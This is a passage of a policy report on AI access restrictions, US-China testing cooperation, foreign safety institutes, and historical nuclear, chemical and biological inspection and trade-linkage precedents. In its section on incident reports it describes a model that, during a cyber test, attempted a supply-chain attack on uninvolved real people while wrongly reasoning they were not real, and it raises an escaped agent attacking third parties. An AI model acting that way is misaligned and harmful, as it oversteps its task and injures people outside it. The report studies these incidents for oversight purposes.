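The legal basis for restricting access is also uncertain. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. But a contributor to the Harvard Law Review's blog points to a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology in it. Someone who queries Fable sees its answers but not its weights. If a court ruled that this is not an export, foreign testers could query American models without a licence.

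The US government lifted the restrictions in stages. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed listed American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In announcing this, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its strongest models, with staff and computing power to help officials test them.

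Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5. Two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander described it as available only to approved American users, while Anthropic negotiated with the government over access for other users. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval to add trusted partners. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree. The licence requirement lasted 18 days, but the companies still needed government permission after it ended.

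### Whether allied testers lost access

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that the US order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version.

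Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards by attacking them before the launch. It almost certainly lost access to both models on June 12 along with everyone else, and Chatham House lists foreign safety institutes among those affected by the curbs. But neither Anthropic nor Chatham House names the British institute, and it may have kept a preview version. It had access to Mythos 5 in July, when it ran cyber tests on the model.

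Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift. On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which fits that policy only if US testers had finished with the model first.

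The administration withdrew the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Such a delay is less drastic than a ban, and a government has a fair reason to check its own systems against a new model before anyone else sees it. But testing before release can lead a developer to change a model's safeguards or postpone its launch. If the American review takes up all the time before the launch, British testers can only report on a product already in use.

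No law protected the institute's access, which had always depended on the goodwill of companies. Researchers at the University of Surrey propose that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would have covered the request in September, but it is less clear whether the US government would honour one in a panic like June's.

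### Reports of incidents

After the institute obtained Mythos 5, it discovered behaviour that other countries needed to know about. During a cyber test in July, the model tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

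A British public body published a report on a failure in an American product, and developers everywhere, including in China, could read it. The report required no treaty or hotline, but it did require access to the model, because an institute has to run a model to discover how it misbehaves.

Confidential reports are harder to share. A short warning that a model has escaped and is attacking banks contains no personal data and little that a regulator would class as important. The logs that show how the model escaped may describe a bank's network in detail, so they might be classed as important data. China exempts personal information that someone urgently needs to send abroad to protect lives, health or property, but it does not exempt important data, and a review can take 45 working days, or nine weeks. A separate Chinese regulation of 2021 forbids giving undisclosed software flaws to foreign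 organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese institute's model found a new flaw in a German control system, the institute could warn the German manufacturer, but not British testers who wanted to know whether their own models could find it.

On October 9, 2026, President Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The US government could use these reports to warn other governments, but nothing obliges it to, and the planned incident channel with Beijing would not require it to either.

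### What the safety institutes have tested together

The institutes founded their international network in November 2024. In December 2025 they dropped the word "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. China is not a member. Its nearest equivalent is the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, a coalition launched in February 2025 that includes two agencies with direct government ties.

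The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the first joint testing exercise in late 2024. They all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They mainly learned that small differences in procedure, and in how each tester ran the model, could change the scores. Two governments might therefore disagree about whether a model is dangerous only because they tested it differently.

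Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025. Testers gave more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Humans and another AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader varied between types of harm and between languages, and a country that tested only in English would have missed the differences between languages.

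In the third exercise, on AI agents, Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The testers ran tasks from public benchmarks on a mix of open and closed models.

These exercises needed almost nothing that governments restrict. Most of the models were free to download, and the test material was either public or translated by the testers. This helps explain why the exercises ran smoothly, but it also limits how much they show about joint testing of a model like Mythos. Institutes do test whether the strongest closed models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but they do so under separate arrangements with each company, and those arrangements broke down in 2026.

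### Copying, theft and the case for restrictions

Distillation means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one by sending the stronger model many questions and training on its answers. This requires only an account, not access to the stronger model's weights. Shortly before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the memorandum accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, and called for agencies and companies to share intelligence and coordinate their defences.

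The memorandum makes foreign testing more suspect because testers, like people trying to copy a model, send it many unusual questions and keep the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of sending its models more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The second joint exercise, with 6,000 prompts and two models, needed only about 12,000 queries. A cap on queries could therefore allow such tests while leaving little room for large-scale copying. But Anthropic put the smallest of the three campaigns at about 150,000 queries, only about a dozen times the size of the test. Testers also often see a version without safeguards, whose answers would be more useful to a copier.

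The risk of misuse is the stronger argument for restrictions. Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so each additional user is another person whom a criminal could bribe or hack. Excluding the Chinese think tank made sense for that reason, since Anthropic could not have known who else would use the think tank's account. MacCarthy and Schonander, who want the United States and China to cooperate, would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

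The argument for restricting access is much weaker for allied testers, who look for the flaws that the restrictions are supposed to contain. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign institutes leaves the United States no better prepared for a crisis and weakens the evidence it would need. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access to find models' weaknesses as the models become more sophisticated. Giving a vetted institute access does add some risk of theft, but the increase is small compared with the risk from the 150 organisations that Anthropic had already let in.

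### Testing without moving data or models

Testers need no permission to examine a model that its developer has released for download. The American institute CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025. This access currently favours the United States, which can download most Chinese models, while China cannot study the strongest American ones. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private fear in China of Mythos, one of these closed models. If Beijing goes ahead with the limits on downloadable models that it discussed in mid-2026, American testers will lose their easiest way of examining Chinese AI.

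For a closed model, a foreign institute can send its test to the developer, which runs it and returns the scores. The developer keeps the weights, and a Chinese developer could keep its users' data in China. However, the developer sees the questions and can train the next model to pass them, so a secret question may be useful only once. More precise results also require more questions. If a model passes half of 100 questions, its true pass rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. Narrowing that to 45 to 55 percent takes about 400 questions, so 2,000 secret questions would last for five tests.

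The foreign institute must also trust that the developer ran the right model and reported the scores honestly. Britain's pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined points to a possible remedy, which is to run the test inside a protected area of a chip, so that the developer need not see the questions and the tester need not see the weights. Between rivals, control of the chip's keys is a problem for this method, as it is for location checks.

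Supervised testing on site removes some of this doubt. Foreign experts travel to the developer, watch the model load, put their own questions to it on an isolated machine, and take home only notes that both sides have approved. This would satisfy most data localization rules, but not an order like June's, which also applied to foreigners inside the United States. Visits are also short, while a serious test of an agent can take weeks. The July incident raises another concern. If an agent escaped during a visiting team's test and attacked a third party, the two governments would be left arguing over who was responsible.

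The least demanding option is for the two sides to share only their methods of testing for dangers, with each side testing its own models. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel" and thinks it suits two powers that do not trust each other. Private organisations have shown that some of this is possible. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019 and written a joint glossary of AI terms. China Focus attributes the talks' survival partly to funding that came from neither government.

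Some methods are dangerous to share because a good test for an ability can show how to build it. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves a model's safety against how much it improves its capabilities. For example, he argues that a country should want even its adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure these effects so exactly, and a test of whether a model can design a new pathogen would be hard to score this way. For such cases, he would discuss only the general approach.

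Exchanging methods also does not prove that anyone has used them. Sheehan accepts this, and expects the talks to build confidence that the other side understands the risks, whatever its intentions. An American official who hears a careful Chinese account of testing for pathogen design learns that somebody in Beijing takes the danger seriously, but not whether anyone ran the test on the latest model.

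## Industrial secrets and inspections in past arms control

Governments have tried before to let foreign inspectors into plants with valuable trade secrets. They succeeded with nuclear power around 1970 and with the chemical industry in the 1990s, and failed with biotechnology in 2001. Companies raised much the same objection each time, that an inspector looking for weapons could also learn how they make their products. AI companies and chipmakers would have the same worry.

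### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear work through records and inspections, known as safeguards. The treaty doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards.

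West Germany, Japan and Italy had growing nuclear industries and disliked this arrangement. Bertrand Goldschmidt recalls in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that the industrialised countries feared espionage and a handicap in world competition, since the nuclear powers would escape inspection and could use military research in civilian products.

Vaynman and Volpe found in diplomatic records that West German officials also suspected Moscow would use IAEA inspectors as industrial spies. A cable to Australia's Department of External Affairs (1968) reports a conversation with Rolf Ramisch of the West German foreign office, who said industry worried most about the plants that make and process reactor fuel. Small adjustments to the fuel could be worth a great deal over the years, and he claimed that some American fuel companies shared the concern. Ramisch contradicted his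 own ambassador, who had called espionage a dead issue.

President Lyndon Johnson made the main American concession on December 2, 1967, when he offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. According to a declassified history of the talks released by the U.S. State Department, West Germany's foreign minister, Willy Brandt, called Johnson's offer "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". The Soviet Union refused to do the same, and American diplomats told Romania that Moscow would never sign a treaty that imposed safeguards on everyone.

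The other concession limited what inspectors could see. A committee of IAEA members held 82 sessions in 1970 and 1971 to write a standard safeguards agreement. *Safeguards* (Ungerer, 1971), written by West Germany's representative, lists the agreement's protections. Inspectors would normally visit only agreed points in a plant, the agreement capped their workload, and a government could reject an individual inspector. The agency had to ask for as little information as possible and keep commercial secrets confidential. A state could also have the agency examine its most sensitive design documents on site instead of handing them over.

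Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing alongside Ungerer, explained the approach that industry wanted. Inspectors would divide the nuclear fuel cycle into blocks and watch the material passing between them, leaving the work inside each block undisturbed. The accounting is simple:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 520 kg and closes with 78 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. An inspector can work this out without knowing how the plant processes the plutonium. Measurement error limits this method. Ramisch warned that 1 to 2 percent of the plutonium forecast for 1980, the margin of error at the time, would be enough for several hundred weapons, although according to the Australian cable most of it would be unsuitable.

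West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. Johnson's offer took effect only in December 1980, and its practical reach was small. In 1986 the IAEA inspected nine facilities in the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union combined, according to von Baeckmann's *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*. That took about 900 person-days, compared with 7,400 in countries without nuclear weapons. Early planners had suggested a fifth to a third of the effort that full safeguards would require, but the agency never reached that level. A nuclear power also needed only to give notice to withdraw material from inspection.

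Goldschmidt considered the offer mostly psychological and compared it to letting a traveller choose which suitcases customs officers may open. But it mattered to the governments that had to sign. In talking points from 1969, reproduced in U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*, West Germany attached "vital importance" to the American promise because it would prevent competitive disadvantages. Carter (1978), in *Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement on Nuclear Safeguards*, gave the same purpose when he asked senators to approve the arrangement. West Germany also had a security reason to accept inspections, which could reassure Moscow that the country was not secretly building a bomb. The industrial concessions therefore probably helped, but they can't explain the whole result.

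### Chemical inspections and managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, inspectors visit ordinary companies because many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and can be turned into mustard gas. An inspector walking through a plant could learn about its equipment, output and customers.

Chemical companies were divided over such inspections until the late 1980s. In 1989 their representatives met officials from 70 governments and issued a joint statement supporting a chemical weapons ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Secrecy remained one of the main issues in the negotiations, and companies helped settle it. *Industry, business support CWC*, a fact sheet from the campaign for American ratification, credits the industry with helping write the rules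 on inspections and confidential information. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, ran seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. Governments held trials too, including one that Australia reported in a February 1992 paper listed by the United Nations.

The resulting rules include managed access for challenge inspections, the most intrusive kind of visit, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory. Under managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random. It may also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether banned or listed substances are present. If the host hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item is unrelated to chemical weapons.

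The opening statement at an April 1997 hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, set out American opponents' concern that foreign competitors could abuse the treaty for industrial espionage. The chemical industry, which was most exposed to this risk, supported the treaty. Its manufacturers' association represented 193 companies with more than 90 percent of American capacity for basic chemicals, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Another campaign document, *Business backs the CWC*, quotes the association's president warning that staying out could cost hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales. Both documents come from the treaty's supporters, but a trade association would hardly have lobbied for inspections that it expected to ruin its members.

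The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, and routine inspections have since become normal, with about 240 a year at industrial sites before the pandemic. But no member requested a challenge inspection, which is more intrusive, in the convention's first 25 years. American law also allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. Managed access has therefore worked well for getting companies to accept a treaty, but no challenge inspection has tested it against a government determined to cheat.

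### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add them. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their biodefense programmes and certain laboratories and factories, allowed small teams to visit some declared sites, and provided for investigations when one state suspected another of breaking the treaty.

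Drug companies had more to lose from a sample than chemical companies. A few cells of a commercial strain can contain the results of years of work, and a competitor could grow more from them. The draft offered managed access and gave the host considerable control over visits. The main American drug industry association would accept investigations of specific suspicions but opposed routine visits to sites that nobody suspected.

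On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He said the draft would put national security and business secrets at risk without making the ban easier to verify. The negotiations collapsed. Daley writes that disputes over business confidentiality, biodefense and export controls were among those that had held up the negotiations, and the evidence suggests that some of these mattered more than others.

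Business secrecy was a real concern but probably not the decisive reason the United States rejected the inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The American drug and biotechnology associations had supported ratifying the chemical convention, so they did not object to foreign inspectors in principle. Britain and Germany, which also had large drug industries, backed the protocol. A government worried mainly about trade secrets could have asked for stronger managed access, which limits what inspectors can see, instead of rejecting the protocol entirely.

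Biodefense secrecy probably mattered more. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant capable of producing germs, to study the threat. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. Managed access could not easily solve this problem, because the projects looked much like the activity inspectors would be looking for.

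**Doubts that inspections would work** were also well founded. A weapons maker can start with a tiny culture, grow a dangerous quantity in ordinary equipment within days, and clean the equipment afterwards. Inspectors would have little to count, and a report of no violations could create false confidence. Supporters replied, plausibly, that visits would still make cheating riskier and more expensive, but the US government wanted more than that.

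Export controls divided the negotiators along different lines. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western restrictions on biological equipment, and the United States and its allies refused. This dispute made agreement harder, but Mahley did not consider it the main problem, and settling it would not have removed his other objections.

In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Such a system might detect patterns that human inspectors miss, but companies would have to worry about what it could infer from their records.

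### What the successes had in common

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical inspections | Biological protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's role | Helped shape limits on inspections | Ran trials and helped write the rules | Main American drug association opposed routine visits |
| Burden on rivals | Very unequal, eased by the American and British offers | Same formal rules for all members | Same formal rules, but feared most by states with secret biodefense work |
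| What inspectors could recognise | Missing nuclear material | Listed chemicals and unusual production | Few reliable signs |
| Result | Widely accepted | Widely accepted | Abandoned |

Industry's help in designing the rules looks important, but it may have resulted partly from the other conditions. Companies had good reason to help with chemical inspections because they would probably have lost exports otherwise. They could also propose narrow tests because inspectors knew which substances to look for. Three cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed.

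Equal inspection burdens seem less necessary than governments claimed at the time, since the nuclear system succeeded with very unequal ones. West Germany and Japan needed only enough reciprocity to defend the treaty at home. But they were allies of the country making the offer, and rivals might demand much more.

The cases differ most clearly in how easy a violation is to recognise. The easier it is, the narrower an inspection can be, and the fewer secrets a company must expose. One benefit of inspecting the nuclear powers was a technique developed at a British enrichment plant, which von Baeckmann describes as a "yes/no" measurement. It showed whether highly enriched uranium was absent from the plant's pipes, so inspectors did not need a full picture of the process.

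### AI laboratories

AI companies could copy the chemical industry's trial inspections before any treaty exists. An American company might invite British inspectors to verify a declared training run, while a separate team checked which secrets it could reconstruct from the inspectors' notes. The companies would then know which rules to request. Britain's pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined tested one part of such a system but did not include inspecting a whole data center.

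AI companies have less commercial reason to accept inspections than chemical companies did, because chemical companies faced losing sales if the United States stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nvidia might gain if reliable checks replaced some export bans, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI already sell their models without a verification agreement, and would expose their methods for a less obvious commercial return.

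The same rules would also affect the United States and China differently. If inspections were proportional to computing power, ChinaTalk's estimates imply that the United States would have up to six for every one in China. American companies would have more to lose from a leak, to the extent that their training methods are more advanced. In the 1960s, the countries trying to catch up feared espionage most, and the leader could reassure them by opening a few of its own plants to inspection. In AI, the leader would need reassurance, and a few token inspections of Chinese data centers would not provide it.

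A limit on training compute gives inspectors a specific violation to look for, which is a cluster passing the threshold without a declaration. In principle, a monitoring device could report only whether this had happened, as the uranium test did, but nobody has yet built one that a rival could trust.

Computing is also harder to account for than plutonium. Missing plutonium still exists somewhere, so a gap in the books is a reason to look for it. Computing leaves nothing behind to weigh, so if an operator claims that its chips sat idle, inspectors have to rely on logs, power readings or network traffic from that time. The finished model is also easy to hide, since a trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a thumb-sized drive. A stolen copy works as well as the original, much as a stolen bacterial strain does, while a stolen chemical recipe still requires a factory.

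AI secrets may lose their value faster than nuclear fuel designs did, because training methods improve so quickly that a valuable technique may be ordinary in two years. Inspectors could therefore receive some sensitive records after a delay. The delay would have to be short, because otherwise a secret training run could finish before the records arrived.

### Chip factories

Chip factories are a closer match for the nuclear and chemical cases because they make physical objects that inspectors can count. They also have experience with outsiders, such as the engineers from foreign toolmakers who regularly work inside TSMC's plants under confidentiality contracts. However, TSMC chooses these suppliers and can switch to others, while it could not dismiss a treaty inspector so easily.

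An inspector could treat the factory as one of Imai's blocks and compare the silicon wafers entering it with the chips leaving it. But the inspector would need to know the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, which reveals much about the factory's costs and technical progress. TSMC would be reluctant to disclose it to a government that is financing a competitor.

To protect industrial secrets, a sealed counter that both sides had examined could compare working chips, scrap and shipments and report only whether the totals matched. Inspectors could also concentrate on packaging plants, where they would learn less about how the factory makes its wafers. AI processors and phone processors may come off the same production lines, but inspectors could tell them apart at packaging, where AI processors are combined with high-bandwidth memory. They would still miss any unfinished processors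 sent elsewhere, so they would need at least a wafer count from the factory.

A factory also holds its customers' secrets. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Apple and many others, so companies other than the site's owner would have an interest in the inspection rules. Trial inspections would need to involve them too.

### Where the comparison fails

In the nuclear and chemical cases, governments banned weapons and left most civilian business alone. Goldschmidt reads the NPT as allowing every peaceful activity short of a nuclear explosion, including steps that could help produce one. The chemical industry likewise gave up no important product. Advanced AI models, by contrast, are both the leading laboratories' main product and what governments may want to control. The agreement considered here would preserve much of the laboratories' business because it requires only declaration and monitoring.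 Companies would have far less reason to help design an agreement that capped training, because they would lose much more of their business.

National security exemptions would also do more damage to an AI agreement than they did to the NPT. Johnson's exclusion of sensitive sites from inspection did not undermine the NPT, because the United States was already allowed nuclear weapons. If an AI agreement excluded classified data centers, either country could use one for a forbidden training run. The problem is more like that of biodefense laboratories, where the sites governments most wanted to protect were among those inspectors most needed to see. Inspectors might accept a chip count and power measurements at the fence instead of access to the computers, but even those would reveal something about military computing capacity to a rival.

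## Trade rewards and trade penalties in past arms control

A government that would lose from an AI agreement may still sign if another government compensates it. In past arms control, governments often offered trade benefits as compensation. Negotiators call this "issue linkage", which means exchanging a concession on one matter for a concession on another.

Suppose state A fears an AI disaster more than state B does, and A's trade barriers hurt B's exporters. The invented numbers below are each state's gains and losses.

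| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI | +3 | −1 |
| Trade relief | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

B would refuse the AI limits by themselves, and A would refuse the trade relief by itself. If they sign both, each gains 2.

The package works because A and B care most about different things. If both cared most about the same issue, they would have nothing to exchange. *Levels of Linkage*, a study of 70 European Union agreements, found that consensus among the member states depended on this kind of exchange within a single agreement. In the negotiations on trade in services, for example, the protectionist states let the European Commission screen national laws, and the liberal states gave up the legal principle they had wanted.

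Economic nationalism can both help and hinder such a deal. It creates the tariffs and export controls that A can offer to remove. But a government that sees its protected industries as part of the nation's strength will want more in return for exposing them to foreign competition. If A values the trade relief it gives at −3 instead of −1, its total falls to zero and it has no reason to sign. A government may also impose a new restriction mainly to win concessions for lifting it.

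A could threaten B instead of rewarding it. If A threatens new trade barriers that would make B lose 3 unless it accepts the AI limits, B does better to accept and lose 1. A gives up nothing, but B ends up worse off than before the threat and will look for a way out of the limits.

### How a linked deal comes apart

A partner can withdraw a trade reward. Suppose B gives up 1 at the start by accepting limits, and A promises trade relief worth 3 over the following years. B should sign only if it thinks the chance of receiving the full reward is better than one in three, which is not demanding. If B has to give up 2.5, the chance has to be better than five in six. The more a government gives up, the more it needs to trust the other side's future trade policy.

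*Levels of Linkage* points out that when governments trade support across separate agreements, whoever gets its agreement first can go back on the second. One EU negotiator called political support "a currency which is easily devalued". Signing everything as a single package removes that temptation at the signing, but the governments still have to carry out the terms afterwards.

Tying a safety agreement to a trade deal also means that a dispute over either can end both. Suppose a safety agreement has a 5 percent chance each year of collapsing for its own reasons, which gives it a 77 percent chance of lasting five years. If the two governments tie it to a trade deal with a 20 percent chance of collapsing each year, and agree that the failure of either ends both, its chance of lasting five years drops to about 25 percent.

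*Linkage Politics* (Lohmann, 1997) models a similar danger in linking domestic and international bargains. A broken promise at home can end cooperation abroad, and vice versa, though a strong commitment at one level can also support a weak one at the other. Lohmann found that, under some conditions, governments do better to keep the two kinds of bargain separate.

### What happened when governments offered trade for an alliance

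Famous bargains are poor evidence that linkage works, because historians remember the ones that succeeded. To address this, Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, collected original data on European alliance negotiations that failed between 1860 and 1945 and combined them with the successes recorded in the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions database. Alliances suit the question because governments can easily negotiate a defence pact without mentioning trade, so if trade comes up, one side has probably raised it to get a deal.

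The study used matching, which pairs each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not, and then compares how often the two groups ended in a treaty. Without the pairing, a difference might arise only because governments offered trade to partners who were likely to sign anyway.

*Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast's dissertation at the University of Michigan, estimates that adding an economic dimension, such as an offer of trade, raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. If, hypothetically, 40 out of 100 comparable negotiations would have succeeded without an offer, about 76 would have succeeded with one.

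That is a very large effect, and there are reasons to think it is an overestimate. Matching can only account for differences that the records show. A foreign minister who privately sensed that a deal was close may have added a trade clause for that reason. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) also lists missing data as an obstacle. Archives may record that talks failed without mentioning that one side had offered trade, and each omission makes the offers look more successful than they were. The same article found no positive effect between 1815 and 1859, when, Poast thinks, governments would not have seen such offers as valuable, though there were few cases from those years.

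In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013), Poast also tested whether trade provisions in alliances made governments more likely to keep their promises. The test used buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were. These states have trouble holding allies to their promises because defending them is so dangerous. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies, fewer attacks by third parties, and fewer invasions and occupations than those in alliances without such provisions. The provisions may not explain the whole difference, since an ally that wanted a country's trade already had a reason to defend it.

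All these governments were negotiating with prospective allies, whereas an AI agreement between the United States and China would be between rivals, who have less in common to build on. Poast's later book, *Arguing About Alliances*, explains success mainly by whether the parties had compatible war plans and whether they had attractive alternatives to a deal. In *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which discusses the book, the political scientist Tongfi Kim doubted that the years before 1945 are the best guide to this century. Alliances have since become more unequal, and nuclear weapons and the end of colonial empires have changed what allies want from each other. The 36 points are good evidence that trade can close a deal, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often it would do so in AI.

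### Whether linked treaties are better enforced

When a state breaks a treaty, the other members have to punish it themselves, usually by withdrawing their own cooperation, because there is no world police force to do it. Economists disagree about whether linking treaties makes this punishment stronger.

The argument for linking treaties is that one with enforcement power to spare can help enforce another. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, measures each agreement's enforcement power as the expected loss from punishment minus the expected gain from cheating. Suppose a government would gain 2 and lose 5 by cheating on a trade pact, and gain 6 and lose 4 by cheating on an AI limit. The AI limit would fail by itself. If cheating on either agreement ends both, a government that cheats on both gains 8 and loses 9, so both agreements hold.

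Linking the two agreements can also backfire. If the secret AI run is worth 8 instead of 6, the government gains 10 and loses 9 by breaking both agreements, so the trade pact, which was safe by itself, collapses along with the AI limit.

Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, is more sceptical. When two issues are unrelated, linking them in Limão's model only moves enforcement from one to the other. If two countries have already cut tariffs as far as the threat of retaliation allows, they can enforce stricter limits elsewhere only by accepting higher tariffs. Limão cites an experiment on collusion between firms in which contact in two markets increased cooperation in one and reduced it in the other.

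In the model, linkage adds enforcement if a government gains less from cheating on both matters at once than the combined gains from cheating on each alone. For trade and environmental taxes, Limão finds that this requires harm that crosses borders, a government that cares a great deal about the harm, and import-competing industries without too much political power. AI risks cross borders, but the third condition is harder to meet under economic nationalists, who tend to give such industries more weight.

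Chips look like the wrong thing to link to an AI agreement on this test. A state that trains a forbidden model while cutting off its rival's chips probably gains more than it would from the two acts separately, because the rival can't catch up. If that raises the gain from 8 to 11 in the first example, the linked agreement fails. Cheating on soybean tariffs wouldn't add to the gain in this way. Spagnolo replies that separating the agreements doesn't remove the temptation, since a government can still break both on the same day. Separation helps if independent agencies run the two policies and would not cheat together. American export controls don't meet that condition, because BIS answers to the president.

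These models involve two governments that know each other's interests. The empirical evidence on linkage is mixed. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, contrasts studies that found linkage sped up farm trade talks with one that found little evidence that creditors get governments to repay debts by threatening their trade.

### Nuclear technology as a reward

The best-known reward in arms control is in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members able to help others develop nuclear energy are supposed to do so. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons pressed for this promise during the negotiations because they were giving up the bomb while others kept it.

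In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Although India had not joined the treaty, the main suppliers began meeting in London the next year to tighten export rules for all countries, including treaty members. The suppliers, who became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published guidelines in 1978 that urged restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Developing countries complained that a group of exporters had changed a promise made to them in the treaty.

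The suppliers could answer that the same treaty forbids them to help anyone build a bomb, and that an enrichment plant can make both reactor fuel and bomb material. The complaint was stronger in 2008, when the group exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. India was still outside the treaty and by then openly had nuclear weapons, yet it got trade that the treaty's members had been told was a benefit of giving up such weapons.

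The promise of technology probably helped governments reach agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. What they asked for is good evidence that they valued it, but many had security reasons to join anyway. The threat of losing the technology also helped restrain some members. In 1975 the United States warned South Korea that a plan to buy a French plutonium plant put its financing for a power reactor at risk, and Seoul dropped the plan in January 1976. Washington had also put the wider security relationship at stake, so the trade threat does not fully explain the decision. Restrictions on technology caused lasting resentment but did not cause the treaty to collapse. North Korea, the only member to announce its withdrawal, had other grievances.

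A more basic problem with the reward is that, as Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Atomic Assistance*, civilian nuclear aid has itself made weapons programmes more likely. Offering advanced chips in return for an AI limit would have the same problem, because a country needs those same chips to break the limit.

### The chemical trade ban and American ratification

The Chemical Weapons Convention penalizes countries that stay out by restricting trade with them. Members may not trade the most dangerous listed chemicals with non-members. Since April 2000, three years after the treaty came into force, the ban has also covered a second list, which includes the mustard gas ingredient thiodiglycol.

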